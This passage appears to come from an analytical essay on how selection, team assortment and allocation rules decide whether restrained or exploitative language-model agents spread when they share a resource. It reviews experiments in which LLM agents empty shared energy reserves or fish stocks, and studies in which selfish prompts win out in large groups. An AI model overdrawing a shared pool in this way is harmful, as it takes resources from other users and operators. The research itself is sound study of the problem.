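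The market experiment is limited because it used one model and one kind of task, and because the researchers adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. Its main limitation is that the agents did not share a pool. An agent that wrote 400 tokens paid for them itself and left just as many for the others, so its token use was neither restrained nor exploitative. The experiment shows that selection can transform a population of language-model agents within 25 rounds, but it does not show that selection makes them exploit one another.

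### Agents that drain a common stock

Other experiments do give language-model agents a stock they can use up, but most leave out selection. The agents play their strategies, and nobody copies the ones that do best.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, simulated four electricity users who had a surplus by day and a shortage at night, and who shared an energy reserve that replenished itself fastest when half full. All four were copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Their prompt told them to keep their own supply going throughout the run, and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce its future capacity for everyone. They could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

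The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. When it could replenish at least that much, they kept it in good condition. When it could replenish at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they emptied it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs, usually in the second half of the 24 rounds. They could have avoided this by switching off some demand or putting more of their daytime surplus into the reserve. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round's supply only 5% less than the previous round's. The agents' results looked more like those of users who discounted the future by 8% to 10% a round. More reasoning effort helped Gemini considerably but made no significant difference to the other two models.

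Selection played no part in this collapse. The four agents had the same model and prompt, so their strategies did not vary, and none of them was copied. The covariance was therefore zero throughout. A pool can fail just because its agents start out exploitative, so an operator who sees a pool fail cannot conclude that restrained agents have lost out to exploitative ones.

Larger groups can fail even faster. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents running GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, harvested a shared stock of 100 units. What was left after each harvest doubled on average, up to a limit of 100, so taking 2.5 units each would have sustained the stock. Without a leader, the agents took everything in the first cycle in all ten runs. When they elected leaders who proposed a harvesting policy, they lasted an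 average of 5.6 of the six possible cycles.

Elections changed how the agents played but did not remove the reward for taking more. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents, the researchers gave the four candidates for leadership different attitudes. The competitive candidate took 11.5 units per cycle on average, and the altruistic one took 4.7. Nobody copied agents according to their harvests in this experiment, but if an operator had, the competitive prompt would probably have spread within the groups that elections had kept alive.

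*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated something closer to selection. In its simulations with simple rule-following agents, an agent that met a richer one was likely to copy its strategy. The language-model agents, which fished a common lake, only read what some of their peers had done and how they had fared, and then decided what to do. A run ended when the fish ran out or an agent starved.

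In a comparison of three models, groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average when their agents neither learned about their peers nor agreed on a shared rule. Adding only peer learning raised this to just 17.6 rounds, while adding only a vote on a shared rule raised it to 27.1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may have imitated short-term winners. This would fit the replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads if it does better than average, whatever it does to the lake. But the agents did not literally copy strategies, so the equation does not strictly apply to them.

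*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does study copying by payoff, but in a game where players contribute to a pool rather than harvest from one. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to raise 120 units together. If they fall short, they may lose everything they have kept. All six face the same risk, so whoever contributes least can expect to end up with the most, just as overload on the search service leaves the exploitative assistants ahead.

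The researchers had five models play each other, then used the average payoffs to calculate which would spread if players tended to copy those who earned more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same game, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which typically contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the risk of losing everything was 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games if selection determined which model played, and in 76% if the model was chosen at random.

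The result changed when the population was larger than one table. When thirty players were assigned to tables at random, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. A population of seven or eight was enough to produce this change. Group size also mattered in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which combined copying based on payoff with a stock that players could deplete. Selfish instructions prevailed there in groups of 64 but not in groups of four.

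## How different the groups must be

In the two-team example, selection between teams favoured restraint because one team was 80% restrained and the other 20%. If both had been half restrained, they would have left the same number of copies, and the between-group term would have been zero. The table below covers other ways of dividing the same ten restrained and ten exploitative agents between the teams. An exploitative agent still leaves 1 + 2*p* copies, and a restrained one leaves 0.3 fewer.

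| Restrained agents in Teams A and B | Assortment (*F*) | Between-group term (points) | Within-group term (points) | Change in restrained share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.04 | +0.9 | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.16 | +3.7 | −3.4 | +0.3 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | +8.3 | −2.6 | +5.7 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.64 | +14.7 | −1.5 | +13.2 |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | +23.0 | 0 | +23.0 |

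*Assortment*, or *F*, is the share of the variation in strategy that lies between teams. *F* is 0 if all teams have the same mix, and 1 if each team has only one type of agent and the teams differ. With ten agents of each type, the variance of the trait is 0.25. Team averages of 0.8 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.09, so *F* is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36.

Small differences between teams have little effect, because variance grows with the square of the difference. Going from an even split to six and four raises *F* only to 0.04, but going to seven and three raises it to 0.16, which is just enough for restraint to become more common.

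### The condition for restraint to spread

Let *b* be the number of copies each agent gains when its team goes from fully exploitative to fully restrained, and *c* the number a restrained agent gives up relative to its exploitative teammates. In the example *b* is 2 and *c* is 0.3. A team's average fitness is then 1 + (*b* − *c*)*p*. If *V* is the variance of the trait in the whole population, a part *FV* lies between teams and the rest lies within them. In copies per agent, the two terms are therefore

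between-group term = (*b* − *c*)*FV*

within-group term = −*c*(1 − *F*)*V*

and they add up to

(*bF* − *c*)*V*

As long as both types exist, *V* is positive, so restraint spreads if *bF* is greater than *c*. In the example, *F* must exceed 0.3/2, or 0.15. The restrained share of the whole population affects *V*, and therefore the speed of the change, but not its direction. Beheim and Bell (2024) note in *Why cultural distance can promote* that under this kind of fitness rule, altruism is equally likely to evolve in any two populations with the same *F*, however common it is in each.

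The condition is a version of Hamilton's rule, which says that helping spreads if *br* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between the helper and those it helps. *F* can take the place of *r* because Gardner derives the rule from the same covariance as the between-group and within-group terms. In the two-team example, the restrained share of an agent's team is on average 36 points higher for restrained agents than for exploitative ones, and *F* equals this difference.

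Biernaskie (2022), in *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops*, calls this quantity whole-group relatedness, because it counts an agent as a member of its own group. Hamilton's original rule counts only the others, which gives a different threshold but the same conclusion. In a team of ten, an agent that becomes restrained loses a net 0.1 copies, and its nine teammates together gain 1.8. Relatedness to the others must therefore exceed 0.1/1.8, or about 0.056, which is equivalent to an *F* of 0.15.

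Agents can also be exploitative to different degrees, such as by sending thirteen calls instead of ten or twenty. In a model Biernaskie describes, plants compete for light, and a more competitive plant takes a larger share of its neighbourhood's yield but lowers the total. If competitiveness is measured from 0 to 1, selection stops at 1 − *F*, and the neighbourhood then produces a fraction *F* of its maximum yield. If *F* is 0.1, the neighbourhood loses nine-tenths of its possible yield. Plant breeders can avoid this loss by sowing a field with one genotype and comparing whole plots.

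All this assumes that *b* and *c* are constants. Beheim and Bell point out that if fitness does not rise linearly with the group's average, *F* alone is not enough to predict the outcome. They also describe cases where a high *F* can slow the spread of a trait that benefits the group. For example, if a boat needs both a harpooner and a helmsman, grouping similar people together puts harpooners in boats with no helmsman.

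### Teams formed at random

Even random teams differ a little, and small ones differ more. If an operator draws teams of *n* agents at random from a large population, *F* is 1/*n*, because each agent makes up one *n*th of its own team and its teammates are a random sample of everyone else. If half the population is restrained and teams have four agents, a restrained agent's team is on average 62.5% restrained, and an exploitative agent's team is on average 37.5% restrained.

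With teams of four, *F* is 0.25, above the threshold of 0.15, and the restrained share rises from 50% to 52.7% in one step. With teams of ten, *F* is 0.1 and the share falls to 48.6%. The restrained share rises in random teams of up to six and falls in teams of seven or more.

Teams of four are small enough for restraint to spread because an agent gains more from its own restraint than it gives up. An exploitative agent that becomes restrained gives up 0.3 copies, but it raises its team's restrained share by a quarter, which gives it 0.5 back. It still does worse than its exploitative teammates, who also get the 0.5 but give up nothing. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, calls this *weak* altruism: the altruist does worse than its groupmates but better than if it had been selfish. Under *strong* altruism, it does worse in both comparisons, as a restrained agent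 does in a team of ten. Weak altruism can spread in random groups, but strong altruism can spread only if altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance.

Whether a trait is strong altruism also depends on who benefits. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* distinguishes traits that benefit the whole group, including the actor, from traits that benefit only the others. An agent that sends fewer calls gets faster service along with the rest of its team, but one that closes its connections properly just before it shuts down helps only the agents still running. Closing connections this way is therefore strong altruism, however small the team is.

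Small random teams would not preserve restraint on the search service from the earlier examples. In a team of two with a limit of twenty calls, an assistant whose partner sends ten gets 10 answers by also sending ten and 10.7 by sending twenty. If the partner sends twenty, the assistant gets 5.3 answers by sending ten and 6 by sending twenty. Exploitation gets more answers in both cases. If copies are proportional to answers, *F* would have to exceed 0.57 for restraint to spread, but random pairs have an *F* of only 0.5.

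### Copying between teams

Teams that stay together can come to differ from one another much more than randomly formed teams do. Suppose that each period every team fills its places with copies of randomly chosen agents, taking a share 1 − *m* from its own members and a share *m* from the rest of the population. By chance, some agents will be copied several times and others not at all, so over time each team will descend from a few of its original members. Copies from outside the team counteract this by making teams more alike.

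To see how far it goes, pick two agents at random from the same team, allowing the same one to be picked twice. With probability 1/*n* they are the same agent. Otherwise, they are more alike than two strangers only if both were copied inside the team, which has probability (1 − *m*)², and then they are on average as alike as two agents picked from that team a period earlier. The new value of *F* is therefore 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *m*)² times the old one. It stops changing at

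*F* = (1/*n*) / [1 − (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *m*)²]

*Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (Kanwal and Gardner, 2022) gives an equivalent formula for the relatedness of animals that can move between groups without harm.

With teams of ten and 5% of copies from outside, *F* reaches 0.53, well above the threshold of 0.15. With 50% from outside, *F* is only 0.13, little more than the 0.1 of random teams. Restraint gains as long as fewer than about 39% of the copies come from outside. For teams of a hundred, the limit is about 3%, because larger teams differ less by chance and a smaller share of newcomers evens them out. Both limits amount to three or four outside copies per team per period.

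Biologists have often thought that group selection can work only with far less movement between groups than this. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2013) quotes a review that puts the limit at less than one successful migrant per two populations in a population's lifetime. Group selection can work with more movement in the example because the benefit of restraint is almost seven times what the restrained agent gives up.

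The formula leaves out selection, so it gives only the difference between teams that chance would produce. It also assumes that chance makes some agents leave more copies than others. If every agent left exactly one copy, teams would not drift apart. A high *F* helps only if productive teams can grow while others shrink, which a fixed quota of agents for each team would prevent.

An operator can largely choose *m*. It is close to zero if each team serves a different customer and fills vacancies from its own members. A shared prompt library raises it, and if every team adopts the best prompt found anywhere, it is 1. The formula then gives *F* = 1/*n*, the value for random teams, because it assumes that outside copies are a random sample. But if everyone copies the same prompt, no variation is left between or within teams.

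The highest-scoring agent's prompt would probably be an exploitative one. In the two-team example, the exploitative agents in Team A score highest, with 2.6 copies each, but 1.6 of those copies are due to their eight restrained teammates. If the operator gave their prompt to all twenty agents, each agent would leave one copy. Copying Team A as a whole would also copy its restrained agents, but the two teams would then be alike and selection between them would stop.

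Smith argues that cultural differences between groups can survive migration better than genetic ones, because newcomers may conform to local habits or face punishment if they do not. Operators could imitate this by separating the settings that affect the pool from the rest of the configuration. A team could then copy a more accurate prompt from another team but keep its own limit on calls.

*F* also depends on how teams start. It is zero if every team begins with the same mix of agents. If each team consists of copies of a single template and the templates differ, *F* is 1, because there is no variation within teams. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* describes the same two extremes in bacteria, where relatedness is greatest if a single cell founds each colony.

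Different templates may still produce similar behaviour if they run on the same base model. Willis and colleagues asked three models for both public-spirited and selfish strategies in a harvesting game, and ran each strategy against every possible sequence of moves by its opponents. GPT-5.4 Mini's public-spirited strategies held back 67% of the time and its selfish ones 15%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 33% and 12%. Two teams with opposite instructions would therefore differ much less if both ran on Gemini rather than GPT, so a team's prompt is a poor guide to its trait value.

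### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

Willis and colleagues then used these strategies to test the effect of copying in groups of different sizes. They had in mind assistants that share a rate-limited service and belong to different users who never meet. Each of 512 simulated users had one of the three models (the third was Claude Haiku 4.5) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. The models wrote each strategy in words and then turned it into code, rather than choosing individual moves. Each user's assistant ran one of the resulting 9,216 programs, matched to the user's model and attitude.

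The assistants played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, players keep one unit or contribute it, and the group doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all members.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes one unit each.
- In the common-pool game, a restrained player harvests half of its equal share of a stock and an exploitative player takes all of it. If everyone holds back, the stock recovers fully by the next round. If nobody does, it is gone after one round.

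Players knew only how many others had cooperated, not which ones. In each generation the researchers drew new groups at random until every user had played four games. Each user then compared its total payoff with that of one other user from the whole population, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. A user's model and attitude also each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The researchers ran 2,000 generations, repeated each simulation 100 times, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

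| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible in the game (0%) to the highest (100%). In all three games, larger groups had fewer Collective users and much lower welfare.

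Some of the loss in welfare was unrelated to selection, because the same strategies often worked less well in a larger group. In the common-pool game, 64 players who all used Gemini's Collective strategies reached only half of the possible welfare, though the same strategies did well in groups of four. In the collective-risk game, by contrast, groups of four reached 57% of the possible welfare with few Collective users, because small groups with a selfish majority do better in that game than large ones.

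### Was it group selection?

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably kept the Collective attitude common in groups of four in the public goods and common-pool games. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective users, and if such groups do much better than others, their members will be copied more. Willis and colleagues call this explanation likely in their results section but state it as fact in their conclusion.

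The researchers did not split selection into its two terms, so they did not test this explanation directly. Their payoffs and appendix allow a rough check, which is not part of their analysis.

In the public goods game, *b* was 2 and *c* was 1. Since the groups were random, *F* was about 0.25 in groups of four, so *bF* was 0.5, half of what contributors would have needed. A player who contributed one unit got half a unit back. The between-group term favoured contributors, but if each player had either always or never contributed, it would have been only a third as large as the within-group term. Group selection could therefore have slowed the contributors' decline but not stopped it.

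Selection between groups could not have slowed the spread of exploitation by much. A player who never contributes expects to earn half a unit more per round than one who always does, which is a quarter of the range of possible payoffs. Under the experiment's copying rule, a disadvantage that large would leave only the contributors maintained by random changes of attitude, about 2% of the population, or about 1.5% in groups of 64. The actual shares of Collective users were 40% and 11%, respectively, so the two attitudes' payoffs must have been much closer than this, especially in small groups.

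The likely reason is that most strategies were *conditional*, meaning they responded to what other players had done. Gemini's typical Collective strategy in the public goods game was close to contributing only if all three others had contributed in the previous round. If four players follow that rule and start by contributing, each gets two units per round. A player who stops gets 2.5 units once, but only one unit per round after the others stop too. Over a game of 20 rounds, a player therefore gets more by contributing. In a group of 64, a single player has much less influence on the others, and a rule that requires everyone to contribute breaks down as soon as one player doesn't.

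Models from biology support this explanation. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, simulated 400 individuals in persistent groups of twenty that sometimes fought each other. When each individual's contribution level was fixed, contributions stayed close to zero unless selection within groups was weak. With conditional strategies, contributions fell below 10% of the maximum and then recovered to about 80%. The strategy that took over gave nothing when others gave little, but a group in which everyone used it could reach full contribution.

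Schonmann and colleagues also found that altruists who stop cooperating when too few others do can spread at much lower relatedness than unconditional altruists, even with around ten migrants per group per generation. But if such altruists would always do better by never cooperating, they cannot spread in randomly formed groups. Conditional strategies could therefore raise the Collective share in the experiment only to the extent that cooperating benefited the individual player.

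Weak selection also helped to keep the Collective share up. With no selection, random changes of attitude would produce 50% Collective users on average, so 40% in the public goods game means that selection reduced their share. Selection was weak because a user with the worst possible payoff would copy one with the best possible payoff only 73% of the time, compared with 50% when their payoffs were equal.

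The paper's appendix repeats the simulations with selection at a quarter of its original strength and at four times that strength. If selection favoured the Collective attitude, making it stronger should have raised the Collective share. In groups of four, the shares were:

| Strength of selection | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 53% | 26% | 61% |
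| Original | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Four times | 18% | 24% | 12% |

Stronger selection greatly reduced the Collective share in the two games where group selection was supposed to have helped. Groups of 64 still had fewer Collective users than groups of four in every game and at every selection strength, so group size does have an effect, though the explanation for it is doubtful.

The researchers also increased the number of games per generation from four to sixteen, which makes a Collective user less likely to meet only other Collective users. The results hardly changed, which counts against any explanation based on a few users having a lucky series of groups. This does not rule out a between-group term, because *F* in each random group is 1/*n* regardless of the number of games.

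Group selection is more plausible in the common-pool game, where overharvesting in a group of four does not always benefit the player who does it. Under the game's rules, a player who always takes its full share while the other three hold back earns 46 units in 20 rounds, compared with 40 if it also holds back. But if one of the others is already overharvesting, the player earns 23 units by holding back and only 12 by overharvesting too. In a group of 64, a single player barely affects the stock, so if the rest hold back, it earns almost twice as much by overharvesting as by holding back.

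The Collective share is also a misleading measure of restraint in this game. At the original strength of selection, 43% of users in groups of four had Gemini with the Collective attitude and 41% had Gemini with the Selfish one. When selection was four times as strong, 87% had Selfish Gemini, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Strategies that Gemini wrote under selfish instructions evidently preserved the stock in small groups. If we treat the harvest rather than the instruction as the trait, selection may well have favoured restraint here, and the between-group term may have been larger than the within-group term. Testing this would require the harvests and payoffs of each group, which the published averages do not include.

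## How the pool is divided decides the sign

In the two-team example, restraint spread because Team A, where most agents were restrained, earned more copies and could keep all of them. Whether a team can keep what it earns depends on the *allocation rule*, which sets how much of the pool each team receives. A different rule can make restraint decline, even if the agents and their assortment stay the same.

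Suppose every agent costs the same to run, so a team's budget limits its size, and the operator can afford twenty agents in all. If each team's budget is proportional to the number of copies its agents earn, Team A, with 23.6 copies, grows to 12.8 agents, and Team B, with 13.4, shrinks to 7.2. The restrained share of the population rises from 50% to 55.7%, as before.

Many operators would prefer to give each team a fixed quota of ten places, which looks fairer and makes costs easier to plan. Team A's agents still do better, but the team has no room for the extra copies. On average, Team A fills its ten places with 7.8 restrained agents and 2.2 exploitative ones, while Team B fills its ten with 1.6 and 8.4. Both teams leave the same number of copies, so the between-group term is zero, and selection within the teams lowers the restrained share of the population by 2.8 points, to 47.2%.

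The operator could also leave the pool undivided, like the search service that a hundred assistants shared. Suppose each exploitative agent draws two units from the pool, each restrained agent draws one, and each unit produces one copy. Team A's agents then draw 12 units and Team B's draw 18, so the team with fewer restrained agents leaves more copies. In copies per agent, the between-group term is −0.09 and the within-group term is −0.16. Dividing by the average of 1.5 copies per agent gives losses of 6.0 and 10.7 percentage points in the restrained share, which falls to 33.3%. As on the search service, depletion makes no difference, because it affects everyone in the same proportion.

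| Allocation rule | Between-group term (points) | Within-group term (points) | Restrained share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets follow results | +8.3 | −2.6 | 55.7% |
| Fixed equal quotas | 0 | −2.8 | 47.2% |
| One common pool | −6.0 | −10.7 | 33.3% |

Restraint declines under both fixed quotas and a common pool, but much more slowly under quotas, where it takes seven steps to fall as far as it falls in one step under a common pool.

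Sorting the agents into more distinct teams would not help in the common pool. A restrained agent there leaves one fewer copy than an exploitative one, whatever its team, so the between-group and within-group terms always add up to −0.25, the negative of the trait's variance. Assortment only determines how the loss is split between the two terms. With an *F* of 0.36, 36% of the loss appears in the between-group term. If each team contained only one type, all of the loss would appear there, and the restrained share would still fall to 33.3%.

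An operator can also allocate part of the budget by results and divide the rest equally. In the example, restraint becomes more common only if the operator allocates more than about a third of the places by results.

### Hard and soft selection

Biologists call selection under fixed quotas *soft*. Each group contributes the same number of descendants however well it does, so individuals compete only against members of their own group. Under *hard* selection, a group's contribution depends on how much it produces.

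Under soft selection, the between-group term in the Price equation is zero by assumption, as Wade (1985) showed in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*. Groups may differ in composition, and individuals may do much better in some groups than in others, but these differences don't affect how many descendants each group contributes. Selection between groups requires groups to differ in both average fitness and average trait, and the two differences must be correlated. Wade also pointed out that most models of kin selection implicitly assume hard selection.

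Hard selection does not guarantee that selection between groups will favour restraint. In Wade's algebra, the sign of the between-group term depends on the fitness values. Selection in the common pool is hard, since Team B contributes more descendants than Team A, but the between-group term works against restraint. Restraint therefore requires a rule under which restrained groups grow at the expense of other groups.

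A larger pool is no substitute for such a rule. *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria* describes an experiment with bacteria that release siderophores, molecules that capture iron for any cell nearby. Cheats use the siderophores without making any. When the researchers supplied more nutrients, the cooperators did better relative to the cheats but never overtook them. The researchers attributed this to all the competition taking place within one population.

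Dividing resources unequally can increase cooperation, at least in bacteria. *Resource heterogeneity and the evolution of public goods cooperation* (Stilwell, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which cooperation takes up a smaller part of a cell's growth when resources are plentiful, so selection favours more cooperation in rich groups than in poor ones. Under soft selection, every group counts equally, so the overall level of cooperation depends only on the average supply. Under hard selection, rich groups also leave more descendants, which raises cooperation by a factor of roughly 1 + *r*σ²/2, where *r* is the relatedness between neighbours and σ² is the variance in resources.

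To test this, Stilwell and colleagues grew *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in pairs of cultures. Some pairs had one rich and one poor culture, and others had two intermediate cultures with the same average supply. Every 48 hours the researchers mixed each pair and used the mixture to start two fresh cultures, so the culture that had grown more contributed more cells. After twenty rounds, or about 150 generations, cooperation was higher in the unequal pairs. This result depends on cooperation slowing a cell's growth less where resources are plentiful. An operator who gives one team of agents a larger budget cannot assume that cooperating will put those agents at less of a disadvantage.

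### When helping teammates creates competitors

The earlier calculation for teams that stay together put *F* well above the threshold for restraint, but it assumed that productive teams could grow. If every team has a fixed number of places, the extra copies a productive team makes must compete for those places, mostly with other copies from the same team.

Peter Taylor (1992) found in *Altruism in viscous populations* that, in a simple population, this competition exactly cancels the advantage of living among relatives. His model has infinitely many patches, each with *n* breeding places. The breeders on a patch help one another, produce offspring and die. Some of the offspring then move to distant patches, and the locals and newcomers on each patch compete for its *n* places.

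In terms of agent teams, let *m* again be the share of copies that move between teams. As before, *b* is the total number of copies that one agent's restraint gives its team, including itself, and *c* is what that agent gives up. Without competition for places, restraint spreads if *bF* − *c* is positive. Taylor's accounting subtracts the copies that lose their places because of the extra ones. Restraint adds *b* − *c* copies, of which a share 1 − *m* stay in the team. Of the copies they displace, a share 1 − *m* also come from that team. The net effect is therefore

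*bF* − *c* − (1 − *m*)²(*b* − *c*)*F*

The amount of movement also determines *F*. Substituting the formula for *F* from the previous section reduces the whole expression to

(*b*/*n* − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *m*)²*F*]

The part in square brackets is positive whenever there is any movement, so restraint spreads only if *b*/*n* is greater than *c*. This condition doesn't depend on the share of copies that move, because less movement makes teammates more alike but also makes them compete more with each other.

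With *b* = 2, *c* = 0.3 and teams of ten, 5% movement gives an *F* of 0.53. If teams could grow freely, the net effect would be +0.77, but competition for places subtracts 0.82, which leaves −0.05. With 50% movement, the net effect is −0.10. These figures are approximate because Taylor assumed that selection is weak. Restraint spreads only in teams of six or fewer, the same limit as when an operator draws teams at random.

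In the special case of fixed quotas with no movement, an agent competes only with its teammates, so helping the whole team doesn't improve its position. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) expresses the same idea through Hamilton's rule, which still holds if we measure relatedness against an individual's local competitors. When an agent's beneficiaries are also its only competitors, their relatedness measured this way is zero.

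Taylor's result depends on when the helping happens. Suppose four agents start a team, each makes four copies, and the sixteen copies work together just before the operator spreads them over new teams. The condition is still *b*/4 > *c*, which the example meets because 0.5 > 0.3. But each agent now works in a group of sixteen and gets back only 2/16, or 0.125, from its own restraint. Restraint can therefore spread even though the agent gives up more than it gets back. Taylor concluded that the best moment for altruism is just before a population mixes.

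In *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, published the same year, Taylor extended the result to organisms spread over a uniform landscape. Help between neighbours had no effect on whether the helping trait spread, however closely related they were. The exception was an *elastic* environment, one that can make room for extra offspring. Taylor traced the idea to W. D. Hamilton, who had noted in 1964 that altruism spreads more slowly if each group receives a "standard-sized pool of reproductive potential". Fixed team budgets closely match that description. Elasticity also has limits, because no place can expand forever.

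Researchers later found other ways to avoid the cancellation. Kanwal and Gardner showed that the cancellation depends on every individual being equally likely to move. If individuals are more likely to leave when their patch is crowded, the extra offspring of a helpful group no longer push out their relatives. Selection favours this kind of movement. In its simplest form, every patch keeps the same number of residents and the rest leave.

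An operator could do something similar by keeping both teams at ten agents and using Team A's surplus copies to fill places in Team B. The restrained share would again rise to 55.7%. But the transfer makes the teams more alike, so *F* falls from 0.36 to 0.20 after the first step and to 0.14 after the second. That is below the threshold of 0.15, so restraint would begin to decline in the third step unless something made the teams differ again.

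### A simulation with one resource or many

Tim Zandee, Timothy Waring and Andrew Ringsmuth compared a common pool with local ones in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*. Their simulated agents represent human resource users, not AI, but the researchers split selection exactly into the same two terms.

The agents live on a grid of 41 by 41 patches, with at most one agent per patch. At the start, 500 agents occupy ten clusters. Agents harvest a renewable resource, spend energy on upkeep, and grow. Once an agent is large enough, it reproduces into empty neighbouring patches. Agents die if they run out of energy, and become more likely to die as they age. In each step, an agent with a heavier neighbour has a 10% chance of copying that neighbour's traits. The maximum sustainable yield is the largest harvest that the resource can replace. Restrained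 agents never harvest more than this, while unrestrained agents take as much as their size allows.

Each agent also has a colour, and for the analysis the researchers treated all agents of one colour as a group. They did not analyse the transmission term, which includes mutations at birth.

In the global condition, all agents harvested from one stock. In the local condition, each patch had its own stock, and an agent could harvest from its own patch and from neighbouring patches whose occupants gave it access. The resource's total capacity was the same in both conditions.

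| | Global resource | Local resources |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Every run collapsed, at step 123 on average | 98% of runs lasted 1,000 steps |
| Group term for restraint | Negative in 71% of intervals | Positive in 96% of intervals |
| Individual term for restraint | Negative in 78% of intervals | Positive in 12% of intervals |

The figures for the global resource cover the whole run, and those for local resources cover the first half.

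The global condition resembles the common pool in the two-team example. A colour group with more unrestrained harvesters takes more from the stock and leaves more descendants, while the resulting shortage affects every group. Neither term of the Price equation favours restraint for long, and the population grows until it destroys the stock.

Local resources did not prevent overharvesting at first. The agents' total mass peaked at around step 25, and by step 100 only 40% of it remained on average. But unrestrained agents had exhausted their own surroundings and died, while restrained agents who could defend their patches survived. As the resource slowly spread back into the empty areas, the survivors followed it. Selection within groups still opposed restraint most of the time, but selection between groups was stronger. Both terms shrank to about zero near step 300, when restrained harvesting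 had become dominant and left little variation for selection to act on.

The percentages show how often each term was positive or negative, not how large it was. The groups are also only roughly defined. Two clusters could start with the same colour, and agents could change colour by mutation or imitation, so a "group" might include agents that never met. A local stock also gives a restrained agent a direct stake in its own patch, even without a group.

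### The level of the dilemma

Zandee and his colleagues explain the contrast with a rule that Waring and others proposed in 2015. It compares two levels. The level of the dilemma is the scale at which people share the damage from overuse, such as a village or the whole world. The dominant level of selection is the scale at which differences in success matter most for what spreads. The rule predicts that restraint will evolve if the dominant level of selection is at or above the level of the dilemma.

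In the global condition, overuse harmed the whole population, but there was no other population for it to compete with. Groups competed only inside it, below the level of the dilemma. In the local condition, the damage stayed within neighbourhoods, so groups that looked after theirs could outlast groups that did not. (The paper's discussion at one point describes the two levels as equal in the global condition, where the rule would predict restraint. The results section places the dilemma above the level of selection, which fits the outcome.)

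The rule also gives the right answer for the two teams under fixed quotas. Each team suffers from its own overuse, so the dilemma is at the level of the team, but the quotas prevent selection between teams. Selection therefore acts only on individuals, and restraint declines. But the rule is less useful for forecasting than it looks, because we must first measure or model the two terms to find out which level of selection dominates.

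Zandee and colleagues do not think every global resource must collapse. Their agents cannot foresee a shortage or agree to prevent one, whereas people negotiated a treaty to protect the ozone layer.

### Boundaries and monitoring

A resource stays local only if someone can keep others out. Agents in the simulation therefore also inherited rules based on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that had long managed shared resources successfully. One rule determined whether an agent attacked nobody, only neighbours of other colours, or every neighbour. Another determined whether the agent opened its patch to everyone, only its own colour, or nobody. Some agents also monitored others' harvesting and shared only with those who used the same strategy as they did.

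In the local condition, most agents came to defend their patches against agents of other colours, share them with agents of their own colour, and monitor. Selection between groups was the main cause. During the first half of the runs, the group term favoured defence against other colours in 82% of intervals, sharing within a colour in 87%, and monitoring in 94%. Agents that attacked every neighbour soon died out, because fighting used energy and the losers also lost mass.

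These rules depend on one another. Keeping outsiders away allows a group to benefit from its own restraint, but sharing inside the group lets an unrestrained agent exploit its neighbours by harvesting their patches as well as its own. Monitoring prevents much of this exploitation, because restrained monitors refuse to share with unrestrained harvesters. It probably also increases assortment, since agents then share mostly with their own type.

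The starting conditions favoured this outcome. The agents in each cluster began close together with an established combination of rules, and Zandee and colleagues report that group defence and common property dominate when initial assortment is high. In an earlier model by Waring and two other colleagues, common property was not the most successful arrangement. The simulation therefore shows that such rules can spread through selection between groups once clusters of agents hold them, but it gives less reason to expect the rules to arise among agents that start out scattered.

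### Rivalry without selection

Competition between groups can also change behaviour without selection. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that people in a public goods game contributed far more to their group when groups competed. They did so even when the researchers formed new groups every round, so no group lasted long enough to outgrow another. The competition made contributing worthwhile for the individual as well as the group.

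Competition between groups may not be necessary to increase cooperation. Majolo and Romero (2018), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, comment on a finding that giving a group a threshold to reach, with no rival group, increased people's cooperation as much as competition did.

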